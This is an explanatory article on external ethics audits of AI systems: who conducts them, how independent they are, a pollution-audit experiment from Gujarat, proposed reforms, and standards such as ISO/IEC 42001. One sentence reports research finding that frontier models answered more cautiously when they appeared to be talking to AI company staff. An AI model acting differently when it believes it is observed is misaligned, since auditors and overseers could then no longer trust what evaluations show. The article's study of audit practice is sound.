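# External ethics audits of commercial AI systems: who conducts them, what they examine and what makes companies accept them

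## What an external AI ethics audit is

An external AI ethics audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people who do not work for that company. The auditors compare what they find with stated criteria, such as equal treatment of different groups or protection of personal data, and report the results. Some companies commission these audits voluntarily, and others do so because a law requires it. Academics and journalists also conduct audits, which some companies learn about only when the findings are published.

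Every external AI ethics audit examines something against a set of criteria and reports the findings to someone. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) describe an auditor as someone who evaluates an AI system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the company, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court. Much research on AI lacks one of these elements. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, leaving out work on hypothetical models that researchers had trained for themselves and work on abstract fairness with no link to accountability.

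The criteria also have to be checkable. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) ask for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence, which rules out a criterion like "the software is fair."

### A worked example

Suppose a company, the *auditee*, sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers interview the people near the top. An outside auditor takes the applications of 200 men and 200 women and finds that the software recommends 100 of the men (50%) and 70 of the women (35%). Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an *impact ratio* of 0.70.

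The auditor needs a criterion to interpret the number. One option is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The software falls short of that threshold, and the auditor reports this in writing to the company, its customers or the public.

The auditor had *black-box access* if it could only submit applications and read the rankings, without seeing the model or its training data. If the software had passed, an outside body might have issued a *certification*, a written statement that the product meets a standard. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that the certifying or auditing body is itself competent and impartial. *Audit-washing* is the use of a weak or narrow audit to suggest more than it showed. The company would be doing this if it advertised its product as "independently audited for bias" when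 the auditor had checked for sex bias but not for bias by race, age or disability.

The company may accept an audit because a law requires one, or because employers refuse to buy the software without one. *Consumer pressure* comes from individual users and buyers who stop using a product, refuse to buy it, complain or join a boycott. *Advocacy pressure* comes from organised groups that investigate, sue, lobby or campaign. The rejected applicants in this example would struggle to exert consumer pressure because they never bought the software and may not know that it ranked them.

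### Who examines, and who pays

In a *first-party* audit, a company's own staff examine its AI system, so the audit is not external. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm, for example, found that it discriminated against women and led the company to drop it. In a *second-party* audit, the company hires a contractor to examine the system. A *third-party* auditor has no contract with the company.

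These definitions come from Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who also describe a dispute over them. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for pymetrics, which sold software for screening job candidates. They examined the software's code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". The study appeared at a research conference, and members of that research community objected in an open letter, pointing out that pymetrics had paid for the study and that several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

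Other writers classify auditors differently, and they disagree about a consultancy paid by the company that hires it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it a second-party auditor, along with the Big Four accounting firms. Birhane and colleagues call it an *internal* auditor because of the contract, and apply that word even to the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an *external* auditor and keeps "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) count an ostensibly independent firm engaged specifically to audit as a *third* party. Their second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency checking software that it is buying. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the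 second party can even be another team inside the same company.

Newspapers and lawmakers add to the confusion. In September 2026, the trade publication CIO Dive wrote of voluntary audits by "third-party vendors", meaning firms that companies hire themselves. So readers learn little from the phrase "third-party audit" on a product page unless they know who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Systems, companies and neighbouring kinds of review

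An *algorithmic audit* examines one system's data, outputs and effects, using measures such as the impact ratio above. A *governance audit* examines the policies, staff, records and controls by which a company manages its AI systems. It may check, for example, whether anyone tested the ranking software before its release, who has the authority to withdraw it and what happens to an applicant's complaint. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with auditors from 23 organisations. Ten of these organisations worked on governance, five on algorithms and four on both, while the other four supplied software tools. The two kinds of audit can produce different results for the same company, since a company with excellent paperwork may still sell a biased product, and a careless company's product may happen to be unbiased.

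Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use "audit" interchangeably with "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance". Some of the differences affect what a reader may conclude.

An *impact assessment* examines what a system might do to people and usually produces an open-ended list of risks in order of priority, whereas an audit has to reach a determination. Lam and colleagues insist on this difference because a customer or regulator can act on a pass or a fail more readily than on a list. Raji and colleagues add that companies mostly carry out impact assessments on themselves, and that these assessments are broader than audits. Timing is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, separated impact assessments that look ahead from impact evaluations that look back, and listed bias audits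 as a further category, according to Computer Weekly.

A *model evaluation* is a measurement, such as a test of how often the ranking software agrees with experienced recruiters, and anyone can run one. It becomes audit evidence when an independent examiner compares the result with a criterion and takes responsibility for the conclusion. *Red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a system, can support an audit in the same way, or it can simply be a search for unknown faults.

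An audit can lead to certification, but many do not, including nearly all audits by journalists. A certificate shows that a product met the standard, but usually not by how much. Some recent American proposals would create independent verification organisations to certify AI models against specific claims or requirements, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

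### What "ethics" adds to legal compliance

A legal audit checks whether a company complies with the law. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes ethics-based auditing as concerned with what a company ought to do "over and above the existing regulation". The criteria may come from the company's own published principles, an industry standard or an outside body's guidelines.

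New York City's law on hiring software shows how wide the gap can be. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use such tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) points out that the law does not require them to stop using a tool that does badly. An employer could therefore publish the ratio of 0.70 from the example and still comply with this law, though it might face a claim under general discrimination law. An ethics auditor applying a fairness criterion would report that ratio as a failure.

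Fairness is only one such criterion. The auditor of the hiring software would also examine privacy by asking what the company keeps from each application and for how long. Explainability concerns whether a rejected applicant can find out why they were rejected. To assess human oversight, the auditor would check whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking, not just whether the software lets them. Protection of children is rarely an issue in hiring but is the main concern for a companion chatbot.

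Much of this is now covered by law. European data protection law covers privacy, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors. The audits are still called ethics audits, so an "AI ethics audit" today is often partly a compliance check. It is useful to ask which of an audit's criteria the company was legally required to meet.

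### Safety and security audits of frontier models

A separate practice concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as rigorous third-party verification of these companies' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, on the basis of deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

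- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm the user or other people;
- failures of information security, including theft of a model or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", among them addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

Ethics audits cover some of the same risks, including privacy risks such as theft of user data and, for a chatbot popular with teenagers, addiction and self-harm. But the list has no separate category for discrimination between groups, a main subject of ethics audits. The two kinds of audit also differ in which companies they cover. Brundage and colleagues leave out firms that only deploy or integrate another company's model, which would exclude a hiring company that built its ranking software on a rented language model.

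They do argue that an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model underneath. This seems too strong for an impact ratio, which an auditor can compute from the software's outputs regardless of what produced them. But they have a point when it comes to promises about data security or about how the software will behave after the model's next update.

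The separation is fairly recent. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that third-party auditors check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness together. Since then the two fields have gathered separate evidence, and findings from one don't easily apply to the other. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is encouraging about a handful of large developers working with state testers, but it is little evidence of whether a seller of hiring software would fix a poor impact ratio. Similarly, the Ada Lovelace Institute could identify only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit under New York's law, which is a poor result for that law but doesn't show how frontier developers behave.

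### Planning, performing, reporting

Financial auditors divide their work into planning, performing and reporting, and Schiff and colleagues found AI ethics auditors following the same sequence.

*Planning* means deciding what the auditor will examine and the criteria for judging it. For the hiring software, this includes choosing the version, the types of job and the groups to compare, and taking a first look at where the risks lie. In financial auditing, a risk assessment is one part of planning, which is another reason not to mistake a risk assessment for a whole audit.

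*Performing* the audit means gathering and testing evidence. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the software, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the work was sound. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues base their procedure on indirect verification, partly because it costs less where a company has its own audit team, and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge them. The second argument is reasonable, but indirect verification relies heavily on the company submitting honest evidence.

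*Reporting* means drawing a finding from the evidence and delivering it. In finance, the report usually goes to the board of directors and other interested parties.

The borrowed scheme fits hired auditors best. For the wider field, including outsiders with no client, Birhane and colleagues use four stages: discovering which harm to look for, identifying a standard, analysing performance, and communication and advocacy. An uninvited auditor has to find the problem first and later persuade somebody to care about it. AI auditors have not been able to borrow the rules of financial regulation, which set out the auditor's responsibilities at each stage. Lam and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to perform an AI audit.

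### Where the practice came from

The first external auditors of AI systems worked without an invitation from the companies. Social scientists had long run "audit studies", in which they sent employers matched applicants who differed only in, say, race, to see whether the employers treated them differently. In the 2010s researchers and reporters applied similar methods to software, usually without direct access to it. In the best-known case, from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that the company Northpointe sold to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The Gender Shades tests of commercial face-analysis software followed in 2018.

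Companies responded to bad publicity by publishing AI principles. Nandi (2025) notes in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* that Schiff and colleagues date the first wave of these corporate principles to 2016, and that one count had reached about 84 documents on AI ethics by 2019. Someone still had to check whether products followed the principles, and audits came to look like the way to do it. Meta, for example, commissioned an outside civil rights audit of its platform, which in 2020 found failures on issues ranging from voter suppression to hate speech.

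Firms began selling audits to meet this demand. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says that outside audits led to advocacy, advocacy led to policy, and policy created business opportunities for these firms. By 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues had listed 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. Lawmakers have since begun to regulate the sellers. A California act of September 2026, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will require anyone selling or conducting the AI audits it covers to join a public state register first, starting in January 2029.

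## Who conducts the audits, and how independent they are

Certification bodies, non-profits, government institutes, universities and newsrooms audit AI systems, as do commercial firms like those California will register. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of auditor, though individual contracts vary.

| Kind of auditor | Who usually pays | What it can see | Who sees the result | What it tends to miss |
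|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firms (ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI) | The auditee | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes code and data | The auditee, which may publish parts | Questions the client left out |
| Large accounting firms (Deloitte, PwC) | The auditee | Mostly policies, records and staff | The auditee's managers or board | A faulty product behind good records |
| Accredited certifiers (Schellman, BSI) | The auditee | Mostly policies, records and staff | The public sees a certificate, the auditee a full report | Bias or errors in a particular product |
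| Non-profit evaluators (METR, Transluce) | Mostly donors | Public products, plus whatever a developer grants | Often the public, sometimes after redactions | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Government institutes (NIST, the UK AI Security Institute) | Taxpayers | Whatever companies offer or a law requires | The company and the government, and the public in part | Harms that nobody has asked them to measure |
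| Uninvited testers (ProPublica, the Markup, the ACLU) | Readers, donors, universities | Public outputs and data they collect themselves | The public | Internal causes, and systems they cannot reach |

### Firms that companies hire

ORCAA, the consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. ORCAA interviewed people inside and outside the company but read the documentation for only one of its assessments. Raji and colleagues point out that the audit included no independent test of HireVue's data or models. HireVue also handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors of pymetrics, the hiring vendor discussed above, had more access, but they let the company help frame the questions.

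A specialist firm has little power to refuse such terms. O'Neil told the interviewers for *Who Audits the Auditors?* that she could not demand disclosure, because clients "simply won't hire me."

The large accounting firms have long experience of checking records and interviewing managers, which suits them to governance audits. They also sell advice to many of the companies they might audit, which may weaken their audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study of financial auditing in which auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. They also cite an analysis of PwC's inspections of suppliers, which missed several major violations. The analyst attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews in advance. A governance audit of an AI company has the same weakness if the company picks the documents and the interviewees.

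Accredited certifiers check a company against a published standard. In Britain, the national accreditation body UKAS is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A company can meet a management standard even if no outsider has measured how often its product makes mistakes. Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Some certifiers now add technical tests. Desai describes a new American scheme that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

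### Non-profits and government institutes

Non-profit evaluators mostly study frontier models. Many take no fee from the developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can decline to invite them back.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic they would have roughly the same access as its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators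 who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff to find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, predicts that commercial and political interests will decide what gets redacted. Neither offers evidence from a placement, but the worry about familiarity has some support from other industries. Raji and colleagues report an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before.

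Government institutes don't need a company's money, and they can run the same test on many competing products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long done this for face recognition, and companies let it run their models through a software interface without handing them over. In 2026 it began a broader programme for AI models, using test data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers cannot train their models on this data, so the scores are harder to inflate.

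Publicly funded audits can still overlook important problems. For years, NIST's face recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups. NIST began studying these differences after the Gender Shades study, and in 2019 it reported error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for those of white men. Raji and colleagues cite NIST's earlier omission as an example of audit failure, along with the US Food and Drug Administration's reliance on manufacturers' own benchmarks for medical AI.

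Governments can also be open to pressure from the companies they examine. A 2026 US order on reviewing frontier models before release set up what Fortune (2026) called a voluntary collaboration. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days for each review, and that the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objected.

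### Auditors nobody invited

Academics, civil society groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and reporters at ProPublica, the Markup and the Associated Press test AI systems without asking the company. They choose their own questions and usually publish everything. One journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the company the method, data and code, reasoning that nobody has a stronger incentive to find a mistake in the audit.

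These testers often have to collect data in ways that a company's terms of service forbid. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. The face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed watchdog groups. Raji and colleagues, who collected these cases, regard lack of access as the most serious weakness in AI auditing today. They also warn against leaving outside audits only to academics, because the questions that lead to novel papers may not be the ones that matter most to the people affected.

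### What auditors say about their own work

The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives the broadest picture of the trade. Costanza-Chock's team identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation. Of the 152 people who responded, only 56 had taken part in an audit, and many of the others were researchers or advocates. Ninety of the 152 were in the United States. The survey is also dated, since it was done before New York's audit requirement took effect and before the EU adopted its AI Act.

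Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The head of internal audit at a social media company told interviewers that there were "literally no standards." Most auditors had built their own methods, which tended to emphasise measurement. About three quarters checked accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, while about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision.

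About 82% of respondents wanted a legal duty to disclose at least the key results of an audit. But of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their own process, only seven supplied any documentation and only four supplied results. Several said client confidentiality prevented disclosure. The auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field had all published at least one audit. Openness may earn respect, but respondents were also unlikely to name auditors whose work they had never been able to read.

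There was a similar gap in involving the people whom AI systems affect. Nineteen of 46 auditors called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two could link to a method showing that they had done so. The true number is probably higher, because confidentiality may prevent some auditors from proving that they involved affected people. The survey's findings on auditors' influence don't depend on published documents. It found that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% said they lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time.

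### When the auditee chooses and pays

A company that hires its own auditor can look for one likely to pass it. Auditors know this, and one with a reputation for leniency will attract more clients. Car inspection is a well-studied example. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones and are less likely to return to a testing station that has failed their car.

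An auditor can favor a valued client without taking a bribe, by giving it the benefit of the doubt or agreeing to leave an awkward product out of the scope. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, since an auditor whom nobody believes will struggle to find clients. But buyers of AI software can rarely tell a careful audit from a careless one, so reputation is probably a weak check.

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. Wherever the audited organization chose and paid its auditor, an accreditation body accredited the auditors. Auditors in every field had access to confidential information, which outside testers of AI mostly lack. Raji and colleagues conclude that an external audit may work no differently from an internal one if the audited organization picks the auditor, pays it and sets the scope, and the findings have few consequences.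 Their evidence is mostly American and, as they acknowledge, selective.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

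The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. They also barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

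The experiment covered 473 plants. Roughly half carried on as before, and the others entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
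- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more per audit than the least accurate.

Under the old system, back-checks showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

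Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread). The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings. It drops to about 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1%, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

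The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

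### How far it carries over to AI

The market for AI audits has the same basic structure. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict exists in every such market, though they caution that their results come from one setting. The closest AI equivalent is a bias audit of hiring software. A lenient auditor could find a way to report an impact ratio of 0.81, much as the Gujarat auditors reported pollution just under the limit. A second auditor could catch this by recalculating the ratio from the same applications.

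Other criteria cannot be measured with an instrument. Whether a chatbot protects children adequately, for example, is partly a matter of judgement, so two honest auditors may disagree. In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A back-check of an AI ethics audit could therefore differ from the original audit even if both auditors were honest.

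AI products also change quickly, and a company may update its model within the ten days that typically separated an audit from its back-check in Gujarat. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and new kinds of input and output in less than a year. A fair back-check would need a saved copy of the version the first auditor tested. The tester's identity can matter too. Krywko reports that, in work by Transluce, frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to an AI company's staff.

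The largest difference is that a regulator could close Gujarat's plants after the report, whereas an employer in New York City can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the software. The experiment is strong evidence that AI audits would be more truthful if auditors were independently chosen and paid and their work was checked, where they are measuring something definite. It gives much less reason to expect companies to improve their products in response, unless someone can penalise them.

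### Remedies and the objections to them

The most familiar proposal is accreditation by a body that could withdraw its approval from auditors who fell short. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management. Raji and colleagues find good evidence that training and common standards improve audits, but mixed evidence that government licensing does. Accreditation alone does not remove the conflict of interest, since many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite being certified.

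Auditors are unenthusiastic about formal accreditation, which 75 respondents to the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?* ranked last among 13 possible rules. One fear is that it would shut out journalists and community groups, who have exposed many of the known harms. The British government's objection, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), was that the country's AI assurance market was too young for general rules on which firms to approve. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in that market at more than 524, with independent third-party firms a fairly small part of it. The government chose to develop professional certification for individuals first and leave the accreditation of firms for later, according to another law firm, Burges Salmon.

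Pooled funding would directly address how assessors are paid. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a common fund run by an independent non-profit, with rules on who may draw on it. The non-profit would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. But a voluntary fund depends on contributors who can leave, and pooling does little to make assessors independent if each company still picks its own.

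For that reason some proposals have a third body assign the auditor. The objection is that the assigned auditor may lack the necessary expertise. An auditor may need months to understand how a large platform's data fits together, and a random draw could send a specialist in hiring software to examine a medical chatbot. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated fields. The body could also draw only from auditors qualified for the type of system, although in a small field that might leave only two or three to choose from.

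The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines all three ideas. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from companies that opt in and assigns an auditor to each audit. The design is close to Gujarat's, but membership would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where a plant risked closure for not filing, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, some because they had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them. The federation also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which would make the clearinghouse harder to protect from politics.

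A rival plan relies on competition. Fathom, a group campaigning for the plan, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Licensed private organisations would check AI systems against safety outcomes set by government, and companies would opt in to gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty. If companies could choose among competing verifiers, the plan would recreate the problem with car inspections, and much would depend on how readily the government revoked licences.

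Cooling-off periods limit personal ties by barring people from auditing a company they recently worked for or joining one they recently audited. Rotation has a similar purpose and requires a change of auditor after some years. Raji and colleagues report that the evidence for rotation is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but lacks what the old one had learned. Both rules also reduce the number of available auditors. Chiodo, cited by Krywko, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and many people with that experience have worked for the companies in question.

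An audit standards board would supervise the auditors. The model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal, in which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from a client that overstated its profits. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that the board's inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. Manheim and colleagues want an AI version that keeps revising its standards as the technology changes, and that examines how a company develops its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously. They recognise that industry can capture such bodies. Detailed rules also make audits easier to compare, but they can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of thinking.

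### Questions to ask about any auditor

No auditor in the table does well on every count. A newspaper is free of the company's money but sees little of its internal records, and a hired firm may have the opposite problem. Official labels don't always help: the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments of frontier developers without defining who qualifies to make them, as Desai points out. Its six signatories have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Readers of those reports, or of any other audit, can ask:

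- Who chose the auditor, and could the company have replaced it after a bad draft?
- Who paid, and did the fee or future work depend on the result?
- Does the auditor sell the company anything else, or did it help design what it examined?
- Who set the scope, and which products, groups or risks fell outside it?
- Did the auditor run its own tests, or did it review the company's?
- Could it speak to staff, and to people whom the system had affected?
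- Who could edit, delay or withhold the report?
- Has anyone accredited the auditor, and for this kind of work?
- Has anyone else repeated any of the measurements?

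## Choosing the standard to audit against

Even an auditor with no ties to the company can produce a worthless report by deciding what counts as a failure after seeing the results. For example, an auditor who had not committed to the four-fifths rule could correctly note that the hiring software's impact ratio of 0.70 beats last year's figure, or that a rival's product does worse, and pass the company on that basis. Fixing the criteria first prevents this. It also lets a second auditor repeat the work and customers compare companies that went through the same audit.

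Criteria can also conflict, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists among the obstacles to auditing AI. For example, an auditor checking hiring software for racial bias needs data on applicants' race, but a strict privacy rule might forbid the company to collect it. A good set of criteria resolves such conflicts before the audit starts.

The criteria should be public, but the test questions should often be kept private. NIST's new programme, for example, keeps its test data from developers. A developer that has seen the questions can favour versions of its model that happen to answer them well, even if it never trains the model on them. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers, which made its models' scores hard to trust.

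### When a company is judged by its own principles

Auditing a company against its own published principles is a problem because the company chose them. Some principles may be too vague for any evidence to show a breach. The company can also leave out subjects where it expects to do badly, or rewrite a principle that has become inconvenient. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance, and readers would learn little about the product.

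Manheim and colleagues similarly argue that standards written by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and that a company's audits of itself easily turn into "safety-washing", the safety version of audit-washing.

Still, a company's own commitments can be stricter and more specific than any general standard. If the hiring company promises that a recruiter reads every rejected application, an auditor can check whether this happens, and few outside standards are that specific. Such promises work well alongside outside criteria, but if they are the only criteria, the audit report should say that the company wrote them.

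### The main standards

The best-known outside standards examine different things, so passing one says little about the others.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it examines | Main evidence | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies | How an organisation manages its AI | Policies, records, interviews | Whether a particular product is fair or accurate |
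| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US government institute | How an organisation finds and handles AI risks | Whatever the user chooses | It offers no pass |
| SOC 2 | The American accountants' institute, AICPA | Controls over a service's security, privacy and reliability | Records and tests of the controls | Most risks specific to AI |
| AIUC-1 | A start-up that insures AI agents | One AI agent and the controls around it | Attacks on the agent, records | Whether the agent treats groups equally, and how the seller's other agents behave |

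ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation manages AI, as the older ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it. The organisation must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct problems. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives, including controls for data management and the life cycle of an AI system. The organisation decides which controls it needs based on its risk assessment. Sigman works for Schellman, which sells the certification, but acknowledges that a certificate does not guarantee compliance with the EU's AI Act or any other law.

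A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers. The American accreditation body approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm. Until ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, accredited certifiers worked under general rules for certifying management systems. The new standard adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI, conflicts of interest and the length of an audit, and includes a template for the certificate. Because the company hires the certifier, certification under these rules is a second-party audit in the sense used here, although ISO (2025) calls it "third-party".

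Buyers should also check whether the certifier is accredited. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft had come out. To become accredited, a certifier must let the accreditation body watch it perform an audit and review its methods and the competence of its staff. The accreditation body repeats this process every year.

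The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has a similar purpose to ISO/IEC 42001, but it is guidance, and Sigman notes that it has no internationally accepted certification. An auditor can use it only after turning its advice into specific requirements, and two auditors may do this differently. A seller who advertises "NIST-certified" AI based on the framework is claiming a certification that the framework does not provide.

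Two other schemes come closer to the usual subjects of an ethics audit. CertifAIEd, run by the engineers' association IEEE, assesses AI products for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria that an auditor can answer with a yes or a no, which fits Lam and colleagues' demand for criteria that lead to an unambiguous opinion. But a clear criterion can still be weak. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a company has a bias policy, yet would learn almost nothing from this about whether its product is biased.

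### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification, step by step

If the hiring-software company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it first decides which products and departments its management system will cover. It then writes its policies, assesses the risks and effects of its software, and audits itself. According to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), some companies also pay for a rehearsal, called a readiness assessment.

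The certifier works out how long the audit should take. Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, starts from the number of employees who work on AI at any stage, then adjusts for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and dependence on outside suppliers. Starting from the number of staff keeps audits affordable for small companies, but a small company can affect many people. Twenty engineers could build software that ranks a million applicants, and only the adjustments would reflect this.

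The first stage is a document review that usually takes one or two days. The auditor reads the company's policies, risk assessment methods and list of chosen controls, and meets the people responsible for them. At the hiring company, the auditor might notice that the impact assessment covers the recruiters who use the software but not the applicants. The auditor would report this as an "area of concern", and the company could fix it before the next stage. Tamura puts the usual gap between stages at four to twelve weeks. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat the first stage.

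In the second stage, the auditor looks for evidence that the company does what its documents describe. Tamura lists three to nine days or more for this stage, and Sigman lists one to three weeks. If the company's policy requires a bias test before every release, the auditor might choose several releases and ask to see the results and who approved them. An interview with an engineer might reveal what happens when a test goes badly and a customer is waiting for the new version. The auditor also checks whether senior managers review the system and whether anyone corrected the faults found by the company's internal audit.

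A failure to meet a requirement is a *nonconformity*. Schellman calls it major if the company has no procedure for the risk and has not addressed the requirement, and minor if a procedure exists but staff sometimes failed to follow it. Several minor failures on the same requirement can add up to a major one. If the hiring company had promised bias tests and never set any up, it would probably receive a major nonconformity. Skipping the test before one release out of eight would probably be minor. The auditor may also record an "opportunity for improvement", which the company is free to ignore.

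These grades depend on whether the company followed a suitable procedure. A company that tested all eight releases and found a ratio of 0.70 each time has followed its testing procedure in full. The auditor should then ask what the managers did about the result, but the standard sets no minimum ratio for the product.

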